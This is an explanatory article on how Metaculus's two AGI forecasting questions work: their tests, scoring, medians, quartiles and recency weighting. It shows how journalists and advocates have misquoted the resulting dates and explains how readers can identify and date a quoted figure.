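# How Metaculus AGI dates are quoted in news, policy and advocacy, and how to check them

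## What Metaculus asks about AGI and what it publishes

Metaculus is a public forecasting website. Its users estimate how likely an event is, or when it will happen, and the site combines their estimates into one forecast per question. It scores each user once the outcome is known. Topics include elections, wars, epidemics and natural gas storage. According to Metaculus, the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started the site. Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of technologies such as AI.

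Two Metaculus questions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do a very wide range of tasks as well as people. There is no agreed threshold for AGI, and the two questions use different ones. In question 3479 (the weak question), opened in January 2020, Metaculus asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system. In question 5121 (the general question), opened in August 2020, it asks the same about the first "general" system, with harder tests. Journalists, campaigners and officials often quote the resulting dates. *Less Noise, More Truth*, a Metaculus article on the site's methods, lists its AGI question among its most cited.

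The weak question grew out of dissatisfaction with surveys of AI researchers. The background text in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023) describes a "stunning diversity of opinion" in them. In one survey, half of the researchers expected even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth did not expect even odds until 2100 or later. The question began as a complement to the surveys, in the hope that a different group of people, forecasters, could narrow the range.

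### Who forecasts, and how the site scores them

Anyone can sign up to Metaculus, without any background in AI. By late 2026 about 1,900 people had forecast on the general question and about 1,800 on the weak one. Metaculus employs a small group of Pro Forecasters, whom it recruits mostly for their records on the site, but they work on particular projects, and the AGI dates are not their forecast. By default, Metaculus also leaves bots out of the combined forecast on a question page. It runs separate contests for bots, which have become good at forecasting. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that ten Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far from statistically significant.

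Metaculus users enter probabilities without buying or staking anything, so the site is not a prediction market, although people often call it one. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, an entry on a reference site about AI risk, labels the general question a "crowdsourced prediction market question". On a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. Metaculus users instead compete for leaderboard places, medals and, in tournaments, cash prizes. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* is a real market, in play money, and its question matches the general question word for word. A date from Manifold is still a separate forecast by different people.

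Metaculus forecasts differ from answers to an opinion poll because they are scored. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gave probability *p* to the outcome that occurred receives ln(*p*), the natural logarithm of *p*. This score is zero if the forecaster was certain and right, and it falls without limit as *p* approaches zero. On a question about a date, each forecaster draws a probability curve over possible dates, and the height of the curve at the true date replaces *p*. A curve concentrated around the right year therefore scores higher than one spread over the whole century.

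Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses a die roll to explain why its scoring uses a logarithm. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that a six has a 17% chance. If the score were simply the probability given to the actual result, entering 5% would score higher on average than entering 17% (0.80 against 0.72), so forecasters would gain by misreporting their beliefs. With the logarithm, 17% scores higher than 5% (−0.45 against −0.54). Statisticians call a rule "proper" if forecasters get their best average score by reporting what they believe. Metaculus then converts the result into two published scores, a Baseline score that compares the forecast with a flat curve and a Peer score that compares it with everyone else's forecasts.

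Both scores are averaged over the whole scheduled life of the question, and if a question resolves early, the remaining time counts as zero. This makes little difference to most questions, but it leaves very little reward for forecasting AGI. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) opened on 18 January 2020 and is scheduled to close on 1 January 2200. If a system met the criteria in September 2027, fewer than 8 of those 180 years would be scored. The best possible Baseline score on this type of question is 183 points, but a forecaster who had held a perfect forecast since the first day would receive about 8. The question has drawn more than 680 comments, so people plainly take part for other reasons, but the points can't be giving forecasters much incentive to be accurate.

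Metaculus has a strong general record. It reports that its combined forecast placed in the 99.5th percentile of a 2023 tournament with thousands of participants and in the 97.7th a year later, and that events it rates at 70% happen roughly 70% of the time. How far this record carries over to AGI is much less clear. The tournament questions had answers within about a year, but both AGI questions are still open, so forecasters have had no feedback on them. Metaculus also says that individual errors in a crowd balance out "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way". People who choose to forecast AGI on a forecasting website might well share a bias, which nobody can measure until the questions resolve.

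### What a system has to do

The resolution criteria are the written conditions that determine when a question is answered. Each AGI question requires a single system to pass four tests.

| | Weak question (3479) | General question (5121) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
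| Language or knowledge | 90% on a Winograd-type language test | 90% on average across the subjects of MMLU |
| Mathematics or coding | 75th percentile among students on SAT mathematics | 90% on the interview-level problems of APPS, first answer only |
| Game or handiwork | All 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after under 100 hours of play | Assembly of a 1:8 scale model car |
| One unified system | Required | Required |

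In a Turing test, judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was an annual Turing test contest for chatbots, and its silver medal was for a program that could pass as human in text alone. The general question's version is harder because the judges must ask questions designed to favour the human participants and expose the machine. A Winograd test consists of sentences whose pronouns a reader can only interpret with some knowledge of the world, such as "it" in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". The SAT is the American college entrance exam. *Montezuma's Revenge* is a 1980s Atari game that was notoriously hard for AI because a player has to explore for a long time before earning any points.

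According to Longterm Wiki, the general question's knowledge test is based on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions in subjects from law to physics, and its coding test is based on APPS, a collection of programming problems. The system must also assemble the model car, a Ferrari 312 T4 or equivalent, using robotic hardware and instructions written for people. One successful demonstration is enough. The weak question has no comparable test, since all its tasks can be done on a screen.

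Both questions require a single "unified" system, which is easy to overlook. "Unified" here means integrated enough that the system can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe what it is doing while it plays a game. A chatbot for the conversation and a separate program for *Montezuma's Revenge* would not meet the weak question's terms, however well each performed. So a list of benchmarks passed by different AI systems doesn't settle either question.

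Some of the conditions also call for judgement. Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question, and for the general question they have to decide whether a given Turing test was well designed. For the weak question's SAT condition, the system's training data must contain fewer than ten SAT exams. AI companies seldom publish their training data in that detail, so the administrators might be unable to tell whether a system qualified even if it got every problem right. They can end a question without a date by resolving it as "ambiguous" if the facts stay too unclear, or by annulling it if the wording turns out to be defective.

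Neither list mentions jobs, scientific discovery or profits, which many readers have in mind when they see "AGI". According to one analysis summarised by Longterm Wiki, a system could pass all of the general question's tests and still be unable to act independently enough to replace human workers. Conversely, AI could take over a large share of office work while the general question stayed open because no robot had yet assembled the model Ferrari.

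### The median date, the middle half and the latest readings

Metaculus forecasters predict when AGI will arrive by drawing a curve that spreads 100% probability over the possible dates, rather than by naming a single day. The site combines these curves into the community prediction, giving more weight to recent forecasts. Question pages then summarize the combined curve in a few numbers.

The median date is the date by which the combined forecast gives a 50% chance that a system will have met the criteria. The other 50% covers the criteria being met later or never. The median is not the same as the most likely date, and it does not mean that forecasters think AGI will probably have arrived by then.

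The middle half runs from the date by which the forecast gives a 25% chance to the date by which it gives 75%. A quarter of the probability falls before this span and a quarter after it, so even if the forecast is sound, the true date should fall outside the middle half as often as inside.

On 6 December 2026, Metaculus' general question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, had a median date of 15 April 2030. The most recent figure for the weak question comes from a capture (a stored copy of a web page) dated 26 October 2026, which shows 3 September 2027, with a middle half from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. In the same capture, the general question stood at 8 November 2030, with a middle half from 26 March 2028 to October 2036. One search listing dates that capture to 26 July, so the October date may be wrong. Either way, both forecasts had moved quickly since June,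 when the weak question stood at 23 June 2028 and the general question at February 2033.

Neither question had resolved by the October capture, in which other questions are marked "Resolved" but these two are not. The general question was still not marked "Resolved" on its page of 6 December.

If the October date is right, the middle half of the weak question's forecast began a month in the past. A question of this kind resolves to the day a system met the criteria, even if the administrators only establish that later, so a forecaster who suspects that an existing system already qualifies can sensibly put probability on last month. Some of that probability may also come from old forecasts that forecasters never revised.

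The middle half of the general question's forecast runs from about two years and seven months before the median to almost six years after it. Forecasts of this kind usually have a long tail of late dates, because AGI can't arrive much sooner than now but can arrive arbitrarily late. In February 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had 1.7% of the probability on dates after 24 December 2199, the end of its scale.

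A headline has room for a date such as 15 April 2030, but not for the four tests and the probability curve behind it. The date also looks far more exact than it is, because the day and month are calculated from a curve whose middle half was more than eight years wide at the last reading that gave that range. Readers who see only the date will take "AGI" to mean whatever it already meant to them, and will probably read "by 2030" as a prediction instead of even odds. The site's own labels add to the confusion. A web address containing the words "first artificial general intelligence system" opens Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, the easier of the two questions. Anyone who copied the date from there in October and called it the forecast for general AI would have been more than three years too early.

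## Finding which question a quoted date comes from

A reader who sees "Metaculus forecasters expect AGI in 2027" can usually find out within minutes which question the year comes from. If the writer gave a link, it contains the question number. Without a link, the wording may show which question the writer meant. If it doesn't, the reader can compare the date with both questions' medians on the day of writing.

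### Number, wording, date

A Metaculus web address contains a question number followed by a few words. Only the number reliably identifies the question. The weak question is 3479 and the general one is 5121. Addresses for both contain the words "first artificial general intelligence system", probably left over from earlier titles, so two links with the same words can open different questions. In August 2025, Metaculus also showed the weak question, with a median of 19 April 2027, at an address whose only words were "agi-arrival".

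The titles of the two questions differ only in the word "weakly", which a writer can easily drop when shortening the title. The tests are a better clue, if the writer describes them. SAT mathematics or a Winograd test indicates the weak question, and a model car indicates the general one. A two-hour Turing test combined with *Montezuma's Revenge* belongs to neither question and comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 forecasting tournament described in Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines*. The number of forecasters seldom helps, because it is almost the same for both questions.

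The word "AGI" alone is not enough to identify which question a quoted date comes from, because Metaculus also uses it for the easier threshold. The site has a series of related questions with titles such as "Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?", and one of them is about the time between "(weak) AGI" and superintelligence.

Suppose a newspaper had written in late October 2026 that Metaculus forecasters expected AGI in September 2027. The capture from that month shows both medians on one page, 3 September 2027 for the weak question and 8 November 2030 for the general one, so the newspaper must have used the weak question. Its readers would not have learned that the same site had another date 38 months later. A median date implies a 50% chance of AGI by then, but the combined forecast on the general question put the chance by September 2027 below 25%, a level it reached only on 26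 March 2028.

The comparison needs medians from the same day, or close to it, because both dates move a lot. Hadshar recorded the pair for 31 October 2022, and The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives a pair from 2023. The later medians come from Metaculus pages.

| Time of reading | Weak question | General question | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
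| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | about 12 years | Hadshar |
| 2023, by mid-July | January 2026 | October 2031 | 5 years 9 months | The Decoder |
| Winter 2024–25 (readings some weeks apart) | 11 December 2026 | 4 April 2030 | 3 years 4 months | Metaculus, Metaculus |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months | Metaculus |
| Spring 2026 | 11 April 2028 | August 2032 | 4 years 4 months | Metaculus |
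| October 2026 (possibly July) | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 3 years 2 months | Metaculus |

In every row, the two medians are far enough apart to show which question a date comes from, if the writer gave at least a year and the reader knows roughly when the writer looked up the forecast. A date that fits neither median is probably an old figure or some other statistic.

### The weak median as plain "AGI"

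EA Crux Project, a reference site on AI risk, last edited its AGI timelines page on 29 January 2026. The page lists a Metaculus median of November 2027, from more than 1,700 forecasters. Based on the table above, this date can only come from the weak question. That question's median was 17 October 2027 three months earlier and April 2028 a few months later, while the general question's median was 2032 or 2033.

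The mistake does more damage in the site's own table of how the Metaculus median has changed. The row for 2025 has 2030, the row for 2026 has November 2027, and the editors record the change as "-3 years". But 2030 was the general question's median in early 2025, when the weak question's was December 2026. Followed separately, both questions moved the other way over the year. The weak median went from December 2026 to the autumn of 2027, and the general median from April 2030 to June 2033. By switching questions between rows, the editors turned a year in which forecasters moved both dates later into one in which AGI came three years closer. (The table also has a Metaculus median for 2018, two years before either question opened.)

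Calling the weak question "AGI" does less harm if the writer also lists its tests. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave the question's median, then 2036, as the date for the "first AGI". The post also listed all four tests and explained that passing them is easier than being fully as intelligent as a human, so readers who disagreed with the label could still tell what the date referred to.

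### A headline about 2026

The Decoder, a news site about AI, put "human-like AI by 2026" in its headline. The date came from the weak question, whose median was then January 2026. The article uses the word "weak" in its first sentence and later lists the two questions separately, giving October 2031 for the harder, general question. Someone who read only the headline would have come away with a date almost six years earlier than the forecast for the general question.

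The Decoder's article also wrongly described weak AGI as a system that can handle everything a typical college graduate finds easy. Metaculus set only four tests, which it said a college-educated person could easily complete. Passing them is a far lower bar than doing everything graduates find easy, which would include planning a holiday or sorting out a wrong electricity bill.

The Decoder also misdescribed the general question. It wrote that the system should be able to assemble a car "based on a demonstration or human-written instructions", but the criteria require only the scale model. "Demonstration" probably comes from the rule that the machine has to show the ability only once, which the reporter seems to have read as a demonstration for the machine to copy. The article also mentions "challenging intelligence tests" where the criteria have programming problems. Replacing four tests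 with all of a graduate's tasks, and a scale model with a car, makes the forecast look bolder than it was, because the same date is attached to a harder achievement.

One version of the article opens with a summary box that also mixes up the two questions' histories. According to the box, The Decoder had human-like AI arriving "about 25 years earlier than a year ago". The article itself gives October 2042 as the weak question's median a year before, so the shift was about 17 years. The weak median had moved roughly 25 years since early 2020, and the general median had moved about as far in one year, from mid-2057 to October 2031. The box seems to merge these two shifts.

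### "Better than humans at all relevant tasks"

A writer can use the right question and still misdescribe it. In August 2022, John Halstead published a book-length report on climate change from the standpoint of longtermism, the view that influencing the very long-term future is a key moral priority. In the post announcing it, *Climate Change & Longtermism* (Halstead, 2022), he argued that extra effort would do more good on AI, engineered viruses and nuclear war than on climate change, because those problems get much less attention. As evidence about AI, he wrote that Metaculus forecasters thought systems "better than humans at all relevant tasks" would be created in 2042.

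A commenter asked how Halstead got this from the question's criteria. Halstead replied that he had thought this was what AGI meant. He agreed that the criteria did not state it but said he had taken it as implied, and he asked whether he should change the report. The commenter said a more nuanced statement would be better.

The commenter was right about the criteria. Neither question requires a system to be better than humans at everything relevant, or even at most things. For the general question, Metaculus specifies that at least some humans can complete every test, so a machine could pass by matching those people on four tests. Halstead's description is much closer to "human-level machine intelligence", the term in several expert surveys for AI that outperforms people at all tasks. Hadshar lists three such surveys, from 2017 to 2019, with median dates between 2060 and 2068. Attaching that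 description to a Metaculus date put the event about two decades earlier than the surveyed researchers had.

The 2042 in Halstead's August 2022 post probably came from the general question. On 31 October 2022, about two months after the post, that question had a median of 2040 and the weak question had one of 2028. If Halstead had used the weak question's median in August, it would have had to fall by 14 years in those two months. But The Decoder gives October 2042 as the weak question's median about a year before the 2023 article, when the general question was still at mid-2057. Halstead had been working on his report since 2021, so he could have noted the weak question's date in the first half of 2022 and left it in. The next sentence of his post counts slightly against this, because it cites the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of 2040, which she had revised from 2050 in 2022, so he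 had updated at least part of the passage that year.

The description is wrong for both questions. In July 2026, almost four years later, *Climate Change & Longtermism* still contained the sentence unchanged.

### Do forecasters answer the criteria or the idea?

Halstead's reply raises the possibility that most forecasters also read "general AI" as the general idea and skip the list of tests. If so, his sentence might describe what they had in mind better than the criteria do. The commenter conceded that this depends on how much weight forecasters give to the criteria relative to the question's "vibe", but expected the criteria to count for quite a lot. The commenter added that anyone who thinks the criteria and the "vibe" nearly coincide needs to argue for that separately.

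Metaculus will resolve and score both questions by their criteria. This gives forecasters a reason to read the criteria, but only a weak one, because they have so little to gain from their scores on AGI questions. Some people clearly do read them. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the Turing test is the hardest of the weak question's four tests because it is the only one with an adversary, a detail that wouldn't matter to someone answering from a general impression of AGI.

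A comparison within the October 2026 capture points the same way. The question about the time from "(weak) AGI" to the first superintelligent AI had a median of 28.1 months. Adding that to the median date for the weak question gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the general question. If people forecasting on the general question simply had AGI in mind, these medians would imply that superintelligence arrives before AGI. The order makes more sense if those forecasters were allowing extra time for a robot to build the Ferrari. This is at most a hint, because medians from separate questions do not strictly add up, only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, and the middle half of their forecasts ran from 8 months to almost ten years.

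The "key factors" on the question pages suggest the opposite. These are short notes on what might bring the date forward or push it back, and users vote on them. In early December 2026, Metaculus showed a dozen for the general question, including regulation, a war over Taiwan, funding for AI companies and AI that can reliably carry out more than 50 steps. None concerned robots or Turing tests. Several of the same notes had appeared under the weak question a year earlier. The people who write and vote on them seem to be thinking about AI progress as a whole, whichever page they are on. They may be a small and unserious minority, though, since one note under the weak question was about an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna.

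The best evidence on how much the choice of question matters comes from the XPT, whose 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median date for a system that passes a list of tests was 2060, meaning they gave even odds of it by then. The list was harder than the weak question's but easier than the general question's, since it had no robotics. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, this time defined as AI that could cheaply do all human work or transform the world about as much. Across all the experts in the tournament, the median for the tests was 2046, and the probability of AGI by 2070 was 25%.

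These forecasters evidently did not treat a list of tests as a stand-in for AGI. But they were not the Metaculus crowd, and the survey was less rigorous than the tournament and offered no reward for accuracy. Some of its answers are also inconsistent. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI at least even odds by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072, and two more years can hardly explain the difference.

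People who take the criteria literally still disagree about whether they are too easy or too hard. Traders in a tiny play-money market on Manifold, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak*, put the chance that the system that resolves the general question will fall short of real AGI at 76%. The market's creator will decide the outcome, using as a rough standard whether some basic limitation keeps the system from doing things like running a company or developing new medicines. In his published notes, Matuschak, a software researcher, considered GPT-4 already a "weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" and thought the weak question's criteria described something closer to a weak superintelligence.

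If forecasters follow the criteria, the median is a date for passing four tests. A writer who draws conclusions from it about jobs or human extinction has to argue separately that a system that passes them would have those effects, and the XPT answers suggest that many forecasters would not accept that step. If forecasters follow the general idea, "AGI" is a fairer label, but the median combines hundreds of unwritten personal definitions, and it is unclear what the 38 months between the two questions measure. Metaculus could also resolve a question when many of its forecasters do not think AGI has arrived, so even a good score would be weak evidence of whether they were right about AGI.

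Nobody knows how the crowd divides, so the safest alternative to "AGI by 2027" is wording that describes the question and is true on either view: "On Metaculus' question about the first 'weakly general' AI system, which has to pass four set tests, the median date in October 2026 was September 2027."

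## Working out which statistic was quoted

Each AGI question page shows several numbers, so a reader who knows which question was quoted still has to work out which number was used. Metaculus gives the median date, the quartiles (the two ends of the middle half of the forecast), and the probability that falls outside the question's range of dates. A graph also shows the chance of AGI by any given year. Until November 2024 the site also maintained a second combined forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, which could give a different date for the same question.

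The first three readings below come from Metaculus' October 2026 capture of the general question. The last comes from February 2025, when Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed the full set.

| Statistic | General question | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 26 March 2028 | 25% chance by this date |
| Median | 8 November 2030 | 50% chance by this date |
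| Upper quartile | October 2036 | 75% chance by this date, 25% later or never |
| Share beyond the range | 1.7% | Chance of no such system before the end of 2199 |

The share beyond the range covers both the chance that AGI will never arrive and the chance that it will arrive after 2199. In July 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had 1.5% there and 0.1% on dates before March 2020. Hardly anyone can have believed that a system had met the criteria by then, so the 0.1% probably comes from the sliders. Forecasters use them to build curves from up to five smooth, bell-shaped components, whose tails extend in both directions and place some probability on past dates.

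To find the chance of AGI by a particular year, a visitor has to switch the graph to its cumulative view. In the other view, the curve's height is a density (probability per unit of time), which is easy to mistake for a percentage. An example in the Metaculus documentation has a density of 2.97, which would be 297% if read as a probability.

Readers can also mistake a quartile for a median. In February 2025 the lower quartile of the general question was 10 October 2026, and that same winter the median of the weak question was 11 December 2026. A writer who put AGI in "late 2026" could have taken the date from either. The median gives a 50% chance of passing the weak question's easier tests by that date, and the quartile gives a 25% chance of passing the general question's harder ones. Checking only the medians would wrongly rule out the general question, so the reader also has to look for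 wording that indicates a quartile, such as "25%" or "as early as".

### The October 2026 reading, worked through

In October 2026, the forecast on the general question gave a one-in-four chance that no system would meet the criteria by October 2036, including the chance that none ever would. Someone who heard only "2030" would not have guessed this.

The later side of the middle half is also more than twice as wide as the earlier side, at about 71 months compared with 31. Each side holds 25% of the probability, so the forecast had about 9.5% per year just before the median and about 4% per year after it. The probability per year was probably even higher before March 2028. If forecasters put little of the first 25% on dates already past, nearly all of it fell within about 17 months (20 if the capture really dates from July), which is at least 15% per year. The most likely year was therefore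 probably around 2027, well before the median.

"Metaculus predicts AGI in 2030" names a year to which the forecasters gave less than a 10% chance. Spreading each quarter of the probability evenly over its span gives 2030 about 9%, and the true share was probably lower because the curve was apparently falling by then.

"By 2030" is better, but it can mean before the year starts or before it ends. The same rough calculation gives a chance of about 42% by the start of 2030 and just over 50% by the end. For its own questions, Metaculus once defined "by" a date in its documentation and now recommends "before" as much clearer. "Even odds by November 2030" also avoids the ambiguity.

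The median also differs from the average date, because very late dates pull an average later but leave the median where it is. In February 2025, the 1.7% probability beyond 2199 would have made an average about three years later, even if all of it had been on the first day of 2200. Strictly, an average can't be calculated, because part of that 1.7% is on "never", which has no date.

A crowd in which everyone is unsure can produce the same combined curve as one split into camps that are each certain of a different decade. The middle half therefore doesn't show how much forecasters disagree, and "forecasters are divided between 2028 and 2036" would be a guess.

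### How writers have misread medians and quartiles

The Decoder reported that the Metaculus community predicted someone would announce weak AGI "in January 2026", but the forecast on the weak question gave only a 50% chance of an announcement by then.

Forum writers have used the same shorthand. In spring 2022, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum reported that Metaculus "now predicts" the first AGI will become publicly known in 2036. Halstead also stated a median as a flat prediction that year, writing of systems that "will be created in 2042".

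Calling the median the "best single guess" is defensible if a guesser loses a point for every year of error, because naming the median then does best on average. But most readers will take "predicts" to mean that the forecasters think AGI will arrive then, which is a serious misunderstanding when the spread is this wide and lopsided.

Quartiles cause a different mistake. *AGI Timelines*, a newsletter issue from February 2026, reported a lower quartile of 2027 for the general question and explained it as "one in four forecasters thinks we're less than eighteen months away". The lower quartile is the date by which the combined forecast gives a 25% chance of AGI, not the date by which a quarter of forecasters expect it. The same quartile could result if every forecaster gave a 25% chance by that date, so that none thought AGI likely by then, or if a quarter were certain of it and the rest ruled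 it out. The newsletter did better than most reports by also telling readers that the forecast stretched well past 2035.

Metaculus' own wording can mislead readers even when journalists quote it accurately. The documentation calls the community prediction "a consensus of recent forecaster predictions", although the site would calculate it the same way if no two forecasters agreed. On 6 December 2026, Metaculus displayed 15 April 2030 under the label "Current estimate" for its question *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

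Some research also uses the word "average". *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) says the community prediction "merely averages" forecasts, weighted by recency, but Metaculus takes a weighted median for yes-or-no questions. The paper is about scoring rules rather than AGI, but a writer who applied its description to an AGI date would describe the date incorrectly.

### How a few recent forecasts can move the median

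In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong called for a "fire alarm" over how soon AGI might arrive. The post described the Metaculus date as a moving average that might take months to update. A commenter replied that the community prediction favours recent forecasts, and quoted the site's rule of thumb: on a question with *n* forecasters, about √*n* new predictions are needed to change it substantially. The AGI question had 298 forecasters, and √298 is 17.3, which the commenter rounded up to 18. Almost that many predictions had come in over the previous week, and the median had moved from 2043 to 2039. (Those dates fit the weak question, since the general question's median was then in the 2050s.)

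The rule matches the Metaculus documentation of November 2026, except that the site now counts forecasters instead of predictions. Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives newer ones more weight. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) gives the weight as e^√*t*, where *t* is the forecast's number and e is about 2.718. However, the paper numbers the successive forecasts of a single person, which can't be right if the site keeps only one forecast from each.

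With 298 forecasters, the newest forecast has a weight of e^17.26 and the one 18 places earlier has a weight of e^16.73, about 59% as much. The 18 newest forecasters make up 6% of the crowd but hold about 43% of the total weight. Suppose each of them gives an 80% chance of AGI by the old median date, while everyone else still averages 50%. If the site combines the curves as a weighted average, the chance by that date rises to about 63%, and the median moves earlier. The commenter slightly overstated the rule in writing that the prediction "should change substantially" after 18 forecasts, because it would not move if the new forecasts agreed with the old ones.

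By late 2026 the general question had about 1,900 forecasters, so the rule implies that roughly 44 people, just over 2%, could move its median substantially. By the same formula, the newest 190 forecasts hold about 90% of the weight, and the oldest 950 together hold about two millionths. Most of the forecasters therefore no longer have a noticeable influence on the date, though writers often quote their number to show how solid the date is, as EA Crux Project did with its "more than 1,700".

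Metaculus describes the combined forecast to the public as "time-weighted", but a Metaculus employee explains in *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best* that the weight depends on the order of forecasts, not on when people made them. With 1,900 forecasters, a forecast loses half its weight once about 60 other people have forecast after it. That might take a few days after a striking AI result, or months in a quiet period.

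By default, Metaculus also withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster confirms or changes it. This safeguard against stale forecasts has almost no effect on the general question, which runs from August 2020 to December 2199, because 10% of that is about 18 years. A forecast entered in 2026 and then forgotten would stay in until 2044, although newer forecasts would have taken away its weight long before then.

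Recency weighting keeps the date responsive to news, as Metaculus intends, but makes its changes harder to interpret. In the month of the 2022 shift, the number of forecasters on the weak question rose from 284 to 354. If all 70 newcomers were the latest to forecast, they held about 87% of the weight. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether existing forecasters had changed their minds or people with earlier dates had simply joined. Another suspected that alarm on LessWrong had drawn the newcomers. The median alone can't show whether existing forecasters changed their minds, so a claim that "forecasters have brought their AGI date forward" may describe a change in who was forecasting.

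### The discontinued Metaculus Prediction

The community prediction does not take forecasters' track records into account. A commenter quoted in *Metaculus and medians* complains that on Metaculus a random person who is "bullshitting on a topic" counts for as much as an expert. The Metaculus Prediction gave more weight to people with better records. New users started with a reputation of −0.5, which rose or fell as questions resolved, depending on how many points they had earned compared with others.

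It also "extremised" the result, pushing probabilities towards 0% or 100%. The usual argument for this is that if several people each reach 70% from different evidence, their combined evidence would justify a figure above 70%. Metaculus never published the exact formula.

This usually produced better forecasts on yes-or-no questions, though by varying amounts. For those resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports a Brier score (a measure of error, so lower is better) of 0.107, against 0.108 for the community prediction. In a staff analysis of 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, Metaculus found a wider gap, 0.182 against 0.207.

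The AGI questions ask for a date, however, and the order was reversed on 88 resolved AI questions with a range of possible answers. The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.103 and the community prediction 0.096, where lower is again better. One of the analysts explained that the crowd had been overconfident on the questions it did worst on, and extremising made this worse. The gap is small, and none of those questions was about something as distant as AGI, but the result gives little reason to prefer an old AGI date from the Metaculus Prediction to one from the community prediction.

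It is unclear whether Metaculus ever showed this forecast to ordinary visitors on the two AGI pages. In an old update log, Metaculus mentions it on the graphs of range questions, and in the small panels that other websites could embed, "if it's available". But *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023), a study of exchange rate forecasts, notes that the site usually hid it while a question was open. Neither AGI question has ever closed. At one point, experienced users could spend "tachyons", the site's play currency, to unlock it. So some forecasters could probably see an AGI date from the Metaculus Prediction, but most journalists probably could not.

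People who downloaded the data had more statistics to choose from. *Updates to Metaculus API*, a 2024 notice by Metaculus staff member christian, listed separate fields for the community prediction and the Metaculus Prediction. The same update renamed the community field "recency_weighted" and removed another field that held an unweighted version. A chart made from older data could therefore differ from the question page even if every number was copied correctly.

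Metaculus discontinued the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024 and now shows it only in the Aggregation Explorer. A later figure quoted as "the Metaculus prediction" should therefore be the community prediction. The site's documentation still describes its forecasts as "machine learning-optimized" and mentions track records feeding into the Metaculus Prediction, so a writer could easily mistakenly apply those descriptions to a current AGI date. The community prediction weights forecasts only by how recent they are.

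There is no clear documented case of anyone quoting the Metaculus Prediction as the community's AGI date, or the community's date as the Metaculus Prediction. If a date from before November 2024 fits neither community median, the Aggregation Explorer is the place to check whether it was the Metaculus Prediction, but a quartile or an out-of-date median is more likely.

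## Checking how old the figure is: the Our World in Data chart and its copies

Metaculus recalculates both median dates continuously, so a quoted date can be outdated within hours. On 19 April 2022, a blogger found an AGI date of November 2032 at about 2 p.m. and 14 June 2032 at 4:42 p.m. At 5:34 the next morning, it was 6 February 2032. *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022), a post on the blog New Savanna, lists these readings and several later ones. The blogger gives no question number, but the general question's median was still 2040 or later that spring, so the dates must come from the weak question.

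The medians rarely move that much in a day, but over a year or two they have moved several years earlier or later.

### Dating a quoted figure

The age of a quoted figure depends on the day the writer looked at Metaculus. The publication date only gives the latest possible day, since the writer may have had the figure in a draft for months. A phrase such as "as of February 2026" helps only if the writer updated the whole page. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the general question's February 2026 figures in the text as a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. The summary table further down still has the January 2025 figure of a 25% chance by 2027.

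A reader who knows roughly which day a figure comes from can look for a capture of the question page in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, a public store of old web pages. The graph on the live question page also goes back to the start. Longterm Wiki's *AGI Timelines Dashboard* lists a third option, a website that plots both medians over time and lets visitors download the data. The website could mislead visitors in two ways. Its top chart combines Metaculus with Manifold and Kalshi, so a date from that chart is not a Metaculus date. In February 2026, it also still labelled its Metaculus curves "Metaculus Prediction", the name of a forecast that Metaculus had discontinued 15 months earlier.

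The storage date of a capture is occasionally wrong or ambiguous, and readers then have to date it from the page's contents. An autumn 2025 capture of Metaculus' page for the weak question lists news stories from 29 October 2025, so it can't be older than that. Comment counts also help, because they nearly always go up.

The capture dated 26 October 2026 is harder to date, because one search listing puts it at 26 July. It was made after 15 May 2026, when Metaculus resolved a question about Italy's gas storage that the same page shows as resolved. The weak question had 682 comments, up from 617 in June. It had been gaining about seven a month until then, so another 65 by late July would have been a sudden rush, which makes October more likely. But the question's lower quartile was 23 September 2026, which suggests July. In every earlier reading that gave a lower quartile for this question,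 it was at least four months after the day of the reading, and by late October it would have been a month in the past. The page's contents don't settle the date, so a careful writer would say "between July and October 2026".

### The readings

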